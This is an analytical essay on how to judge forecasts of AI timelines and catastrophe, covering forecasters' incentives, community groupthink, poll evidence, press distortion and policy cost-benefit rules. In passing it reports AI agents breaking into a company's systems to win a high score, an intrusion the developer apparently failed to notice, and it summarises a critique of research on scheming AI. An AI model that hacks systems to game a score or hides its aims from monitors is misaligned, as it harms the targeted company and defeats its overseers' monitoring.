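That may be partly true, but the incentives are mixed. A start-up that sells automation benefits from telling investors that automation is near, yet Besiroglu and Erdil were saying in public that AGI was about three decades away. That forecast went against their financial interest, though it may have served their peace of mind. Their optimism about alignment deserves more scepticism, because it serves both. Even so, Barnett and Erdil had defended many of these views at Epoch AI, before the start-up existed, so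 those views are harder to attribute to it.

Erdil's later move to Google DeepMind raises the same difficulty, since by the time he was working there he expected full automation sooner than he had before. His new colleagues may have influenced him, or he may have been responding to the same evidence as everyone else. Forecasters who hadn't changed jobs, such as Eli Lifland, also moved their dates earlier, so the evidence alone could explain Erdil's change, though his colleagues may still have influenced him.

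### Are the warnings marketing?

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry or a single firm gets rules written for its own benefit. On this theory, frightening talk makes Anthropic's product sound powerful and leads to laws that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for Anthropic's competitors and judged that Clark and Dario Amodei weren't faking, based on long experience of corporate nonsense.

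Some evidence suggests that warnings about AI are more than marketing. Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on advanced AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and people such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom had given the same warnings even earlier, with no AI product to sell. If fear were simply good marketing, AI companies should also make it easy for their staff to publish frightening results. But a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

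Amodei's 12 September 2026 call for a slowdown is ambiguous evidence about whether employers influence forecasts. It seemed to go against Anthropic's financial interest, because the company planned to sell shares about two months later, but a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect the companies already in front. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry, disagreed. These responses are roughly what we would expect if each company were acting in its own interest.

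Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so this warning deserves more weight than a social media post. However, lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, because shareholders sue over the ones a company left out.

The charge is more convincing against the claim that "AI is dangerous, so a careful company like ours should build it first" than against the claim that "AI is dangerous". Plenty of people believe AI is dangerous without gaining anything from that belief. But an AI company needs the public to accept that it should build AI first, a conclusion MIRI rejects even though it shares the fear. Transformer calls the combination of the warning and that conclusion "safety-washing". Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety quoted by Albergotti,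 accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but thinks their example still makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI.

#### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a related accusation against people inside the AI safety community in *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019). She argued that people in companies and in organisations that warn about AI gain money and attention by predicting that AGI will arrive soon, and that this can distort a whole field without much deliberate lying. Her opening example was an organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret because revealing them might help someone build AGI sooner, and a colleague of hers admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove.

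Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions seven years later. A real danger would justify this secrecy, but the secrecy would also be very convenient if there were no danger, so an outsider can learn almost nothing from the stated reason. Anthropic did at least show the evidence to four people who didn't work for it and were free to publish a different conclusion.

Taylor's argument looks weaker now in one respect, because AI has improved faster since 2019 than most forecasters expected, and many of them now consider a 20-year forecast from that year cautious. That doesn't show that the secret reasons were good. She was describing why people might make a claim whether or not it was true, which justifies discounting what they say but doesn't show that it is false. She also left out pressures in the other direction. Some people who took short timelines seriously around 2018 kept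 quiet in public because they feared encouraging a race.

### Dissenters have interests too

Everyone in this debate has something to gain or lose, including people who don't work for an AI lab. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI Snake Oil* and have a large readership that likes to see hype debunked. Gary Marcus is famous for doubting the AI industry and would lose much of his standing if he announced that it had been right. These rewards are small compared with shares in an AI company, but people can find it harder to give up their reputation than money.

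As with the executive, the test is how likely Marcus would be to call a new model disappointing even if it were excellent. If that is quite likely, his disappointment is weak evidence, but any praise from him is strong evidence. The joint statement from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps is similarly valuable because people on both sides conceded things that their followers might not have wanted to hear.

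When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares. Few people would take such a risk for something they didn't believe, so his refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is near, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Someone who has sacrificed a lot for a view may also find it especially painful to abandon.

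### Friends, partners and peer review

Social ties can affect forecasts even when nobody's income is at stake. Transformer reports that it would be hard to find an AI safety researcher around San Francisco without close friends, colleagues or partners at the same office or a leading AI company. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at such companies. Cotra works at METR and is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

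Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the community that the article criticises. It would be easier for Transformer to praise that community, so its criticism deserves somewhat more weight than the same words from an outside opponent.

A close community mainly affects forecasts by making its members' errors similar. Averaging ten forecasts cancels out much of the error if the forecasters err independently, but much less if they all read the same posts and argue at the same dinners. If n forecasters are equally accurate individually and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten forecasters is as accurate as that of about 1.8 independent ones, and the average of a hundred is as accurate as that of just under 2. Nobody has measured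 the correlation for AI timelines, but a fifth forecast from the same circle should probably change your mind very little. The formula doesn't show whether the shared error makes the dates too early or too late.

Outside review is one remedy for the influence of a forecaster's employer or social circle, but AI safety researchers often do without it. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, collected the reasons people outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a delay he compared to three years in other fields. Academics complain that newcomers who skip those conferences reinvent existing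 methods.

Peer review in machine learning works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have ChatGPT do the work that ICML, a leading conference, has publicly condemned the practice. Online forums often give faster and more detailed criticism, but the critics mostly share the writer's assumptions. Conference reviewers might notice a missing control group, but they probably couldn't say whether AGI will arrive in 2030 either.

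#### The chimpanzee comparison

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, finds that kind of problem in research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The paper compares this work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, by researchers who loved their animals, hoped for success and relied heavily on striking anecdotes. It finds the same habits in scheming research, along with experiments that lack proper controls and words such as "pretends" that assume what the experiment should test. It adds that a small, tight-knit group who expect AGI soon wrote most of the scheming papers, which creates a constant risk of groupthink.

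Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, pointed out that Summerfield and colleagues want more rigour because they take the danger seriously. Researchers who study scheming can also reply that others can rerun an experiment on an AI model thousands of times, which nobody could do with a chimpanzee. The Hugging Face attack is also evidence against the view that misbehaviour appears only in contrived tests. It is weaker evidence against Summerfield and colleagues' argument, because agents can break into a company's systems to get a high score without a secret long-term plan.

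The complaint about controls is more useful than the one about groupthink, because it identifies what might be wrong with a particular result and how to fix it. Herbert Terrace ran the best-known of the ape projects and hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could form sentences. He changed his mind after studying videotapes in which Nim mostly copied signs his teachers had just made. His verdict was unusually persuasive because he had as large a stake in Nim's success as anyone. Other scientists could also watch the tapes.

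## How do readers judge AI forecasters, and how should they?

Someone who reads in a newspaper that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone usually gets only a number, a name and a job title. Other scientists could watch Terrace's tapes and judge the evidence themselves, but this reader has to decide how far to trust the forecaster.

Researchers could easily measure how much a forecaster's identity affects whether readers believe a forecast. They could show everyone the same forecast but tell different groups, chosen at random, that it came from the head of an AI company, a professor, a campaigner or someone paid by a campaign. Any difference in belief between the groups would be due to the stated source. No such experiment on AI forecasts has turned up, though one may exist. The closest studies change both the speaker and the message, so they can show that a warning worked but not whether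 the speaker was the reason.

### What seems to persuade people

In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans rated arguments for AI regulation as they listened. In the first round, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. The new version was much more persuasive.

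This suggests that an event can convince people who aren't convinced by a famous name. But Engagious gave no effect sizes and didn't randomly assign people to the scripts. It also made other changes, such as replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising.

Field randomly assigned machine-learning researchers to read different texts: Russell's piece on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, so there is no sign that Russell's standing made his text more persuasive. Even if they had changed, the effect of the author couldn't have been separated from that of the argument, because each text differed in both.

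Newcomers to AI risk are easier to persuade than experts. Soares and the physicist Greg Kestin surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The newcomers may have deferred to the speakers or responded to new arguments, which the experts had probably already heard.

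Medical researchers have tested how funding disclosures affect readers' judgments, an experiment that is missing for AI forecasts. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied each trial's quality and funder. For equally good trials, the odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the funder was a company rather than a public agency. Disclosure made advice more misleading in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), where Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid some advisers more if their listeners guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to reveal the arrangement, and the listeners didn't discount enough to make up for it. Readers of AI forecasts could plausibly make either mistake, distrusting good work because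 of its funder or discounting biased advice too little.

### Distrusting the messenger, believing the warning

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies but share some of their fears about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% must hold both views, because the two figures add up to 147%.

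Distrust doesn't seem to mean that people think the warnings are fake. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll that month, only 26% thought AI leaders' extinction warnings were a marketing stunt. A person can believe that Altman is sincere about the danger and still not want him in charge of it. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found much the same about Musk: his warnings affected many respondents, but most didn't trust him to manage the risk. Distrust may even cause some of the fear, because a dangerous technology is more worrying when you think the people in charge of it are irresponsible.

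Trust also depends on how specifically a survey names the source. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found that Americans trusted individual technology giants less than "tech companies" in general, and trusted Facebook least. AI researchers and the public also trust different institutions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that machine-learning researchers rated their trust in the United Nations at 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the US public rated theirs at 1.06. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes earlier work in which people who trusted AI scientists more also supported AI development more. If that still holds, the people most likely to believe a scientist's warning are also the least worried beforehand.

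People can believe a warning without acting on it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the Hugging Face attack, 27% thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

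Campaigners have responded by trying to reach other people's audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI's own YouTube videos received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one collaboration that ControlAI paid for received 1.6 million. View counts don't measure how many people believed the message.

### What officials and journalists did with the labels

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it a smaller improvement than they had expected. David Sacks of the White House posted on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan, a policy adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and said events had effectively disproved it.

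Sacks had a reasonable point about one part of these forecasts. He argued that the leading models had similar abilities, when the "doomers" had expected one company to race ahead by using its AI to improve itself. *AI 2027* did give its leading company too large an advantage over its rivals. But the intelligence explosion it describes doesn't begin until 2027, so a mildly disappointing model in the summer of 2025 was roughly what you would expect whether or not the forecast was right. That model was even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who gives no date.

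The tone had changed a great deal by September 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a meeting in Washington where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both spoke. Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing. That week, Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) praised him for this and compared the warnings to the Salem witch trials. It also described a "sea change" in public opinion in under a year, but it was comparing a December poll about data centres with a September poll about the end of humanity. People can easily be relaxed about data centres and still fear that AI could end humanity.

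The Hugging Face attack was evidence, particularly about how well AI companies supervise their systems. The journalist Jesse Singal writes in *Will AI Kill You?* that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told the company. This should worry anyone who expects companies to keep control of their systems by monitoring them. The attack is much weaker evidence about when superintelligence will arrive or whether it would kill everyone.

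Press attention didn't follow the attack very closely either. The attack happened in July, but Singal places the turning point in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came soon afterwards. Neither the accusation nor the essay required new data, and METR's report on the pace of research didn't appear for another two months. So the change of tone in 2026 was better supported by evidence than the one in 2025, but much of its timing depended on who was speaking.

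Journalists can also change a forecast by accident. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. The Irish Times reported that an Anthropic "whistleblower" put the chance of everyone dying by the 2030 World Cup at more than 10%. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* quotes Coxon as writing that people building AI believe it could kill us before the end of this decade. The Irish Times may have combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is only about 4% by the World Cup.

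### Follow the consensus?

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, points out that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that AI researchers' estimates of extinction are spread so widely that there isn't one. (Mechanize sponsored his post, though this observation doesn't obviously favour the company.)

The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who refuse. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's median was too high.

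One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimistic forecasts may assume that governments will step in. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% without regulation and 2% with it, and thinks regulation is 80% likely. Her overall estimate is 5.6%. It is that low mainly because she expects regulation, so a politician who cited it as a reason not to regulate would be misusing it.

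The rule works better for weaker claims. Most machine-learning researchers in Field's survey agreed that people in their field should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and an outsider can reasonably adopt that view, though the rule doesn't supply a probability.

### Trust a good record?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied this rule to Yudkowsky, the most influential pessimist, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He thought people worried about existential risk gave Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, and that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic forecasts was mixed at best. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people by about the end of that decade. In 2008, he argued with great confidence that AI would make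 a sudden leap, in one place, without needing much computing power.

Critics replied that Garfinkel had singled out Yudkowsky's failures, given weight to opinions Yudkowsky had held at about 20 and later abandoned, and given him too little credit for seeing the alignment problem years before almost anyone else.

The criticism about age is fair for the nanotechnology forecast, which tells us little about what Yudkowsky thinks now. It is weaker for the 2008 example, because he was nearly 30 by then and the forecast came from a theory of how AI develops closely related to the one behind his later pessimism. Companies have since needed enormous amounts of computing power, and several have stayed close together. On the other hand, noticing a problem early is evidence of good judgement about which questions matter, though that is a different skill from assigning probabilities to the answers.

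Garfinkel's examples are therefore a good reason not to copy Yudkowsky's level of confidence, but they can't refute his argument. If you can follow the argument yourself, you don't need to defer to him, so his record matters less. You also can't use track records to choose someone else's p(doom) to copy, because accuracy on short-range questions hasn't predicted how worried forecasters are about 2100.

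### Trust people who argue against their interests?

This rule works only when you can tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests, and people disagree about that. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) observes that calling AI immensely powerful and dangerous helps a company raise money, because it implies that only a few firms can build AI safely, but also frightens customers. Readers could therefore see the same warning as for or against the company's interests, depending on whether they think of investors or customers.

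Readers can also make the mistake of examining only one side's motives. Singal criticises a *New York Times* column in which Cal Newport, a computer scientist, attributed much of the apocalyptic talk to the habits of the rationalist community. Newport contrasted it with the calm of the Chinese government, Nvidia head Jensen Huang and American AI leaders with few ties to that community. Singal replies that nobody has more reason than Huang to oppose a panic. Newport's point still partly holds, since a community can certainly teach its members to talk in a certain way. But Huang's calm isn't a neutral standard, because he sells AI chips.

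Coxon insisted that his resignation announcement was not marketing, though Interia reports that some commentators doubted him. Even a sincere resignation, which looks like the clearest case of arguing against one's interests, is limited evidence, because employees who see the same systems and stay don't make the news. If 1% of a company's 3,000 employees believe that disaster is close, 30 people have a reason to resign with a warning, and one resignation is enough for a week of headlines. Readers would learn more from a survey of the whole staff than from one departure.

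### Discount contrarians?

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism*, an essay by a blogger who used to take many unpopular theories seriously, argues that contrarian views spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. A clever attack on something everyone believes is more fun to read than a careful review concluding that everyone was right, so blog readers get a skewed sense of the evidence. Whenever the blogger looked closely at a contrarian case, on subjects from sleep to medicine, the arguments turned out to be weak.

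One reply was that contrarians in these circles had been right about AI and COVID, and that "when they're right, they're right big-time". Another reply better explained why contrarians usually look wrong, saying that those who are right tend to win people over and stop being contrarian. Suppose 20 out of 100 contrarian claims are true, and over ten years experts come to accept 15 of the true ones and 8 of the false ones. Of the 77 claims that are still contrarian, only 5, or about 6%, are true, compared with 20% of the original 100.

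That filter needs evidence to work. Researchers can test a diet or a drug within ten years, so if a claim about one is still unpopular after a decade, it has probably failed. Nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone until somebody builds one, so that claim's long unpopularity among academics counts against it much less. Claims about the near future are easier to filter, and belief in fast AI progress has become less contrarian partly because AI did improve quickly.

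Discounting people because they are odd is worse. Singal, who donates to effective altruist causes and admits he may be biased, says critics dwell on the sexual habits and social awkwardness of people in the rationalist community. Neither has any plausible connection to how soon AI will automate research. The community's closeness is more relevant. It is a reason to give less weight to its members' agreement with each other, but not to ignore what they say.

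### Ignore p(doom) altogether?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, republished in 2026 with a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability has no authority by itself. People trust numerical forecasts because most of those they see, such as an insurer's, come from a tested method. An estimate of the probability of extinction looks the same but may be only a guess.

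They consider three ways to justify such a number:

- A forecaster can count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. But no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligence. People have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, and neither shows whether anyone can build such a system or control it.
- A forecaster can calculate from a reliable theory. This helps with asteroids because they obey known physical laws, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and society will develop.
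- A forecaster can rely on judgement. This needs some evidence that the person's judgement is good on questions of this kind, and the forecasting tournaments haven't supplied it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, particularly when the restrictions harm some people much more than others. For instance, a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt companies and researchers who depend on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

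Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford and the author of *Prophecy*, told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by what people want, and that AI predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the forecasts do harm, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to those who promise safety.

Her example of cluelessness comes partly from comparing different questions. She contrasts a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 with a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by the end of this century. The first covers an extra hundred years and a less complete disaster, so the two numbers should differ, though probably not by a factor of 80. As for handing over power, the frightened Americans in Quinnipiac's poll didn't want to trust AI companies with it. Some 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards,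 even if this slowed development. The poll can't rule out that they would give too much power to a government.

The usual reply to doubts about these forecasts is that governments have to act under uncertainty anyway. A government that does nothing is treating the risk as small, and it has no validated method for estimating the risk either. One approach is to calculate how high the risk would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of the world's output and far too low a figure for human extinction. A testing law that costs $20 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth pays for itself if the risk is above 0.2%. A pause that costs $5 trillion and halves the risk pays for itself only if the risk is above 10%.

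Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% and someone who puts it at 25% can both support the testing law, but not the pause, without settling their disagreement. The calculation still relies on guesses about how well each policy works, so it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. That objection is strongest against burdensome policies that make sense only if a contested number is high, and weak against less burdensome ones, which may not need an estimate of p(doom). Participants in Engagious's first round supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they were worried about catastrophe.

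### Reading one forecast

In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much. An outsider can do a fair amount to evaluate this forecast without being able to run the model behind it.

The definition is narrower than someone reading only a headline might think, since the milestone is neither superintelligence nor a catastrophe. It is also hard to check, because no company is likely to choose in public between its AI and all its human researchers. People may therefore disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast came true.

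The method depends heavily on one input, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check.

The group's record doesn't suggest a simple way to correct its forecasts, because *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and the later model apparently underestimated it in 2026. Considering the group's incentives doesn't help much either. It sells no AI, but it is famous for a scenario with 2027 in its title, so returning to that year is convenient. However, it published later dates for most of 2026, even though they were less convenient.

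Judging by their method, the forecasters would lose their main reason for moving the date if better data showed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by only a few per cent. Suppose a reader gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if METR's estimate is about right and 10% if it is far too high. The 10% is close to Lifland's position in August, when he gave even a lesser milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. Suppose the reader also sees a 25% chance that companies or governments slow progress enough to delay the milestone beyond 2027.

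| Reader's confidence in METR's estimate | Chance in 2027 if nobody slows down | Chance in 2027 allowing for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15% |
| 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 90% | 55% | 41% |

A reader in the middle row would therefore give "probably in 2027" about a 30% chance. Anthropic's promised analysis of its own data could lower that to 15% or raise it to 41%. The next check would come around mid-2027. If research at Anthropic were still going only about twice as fast as before, the acceleration wouldn't be compounding as it does in the model, and both the reader and the forecasters should move their dates later.
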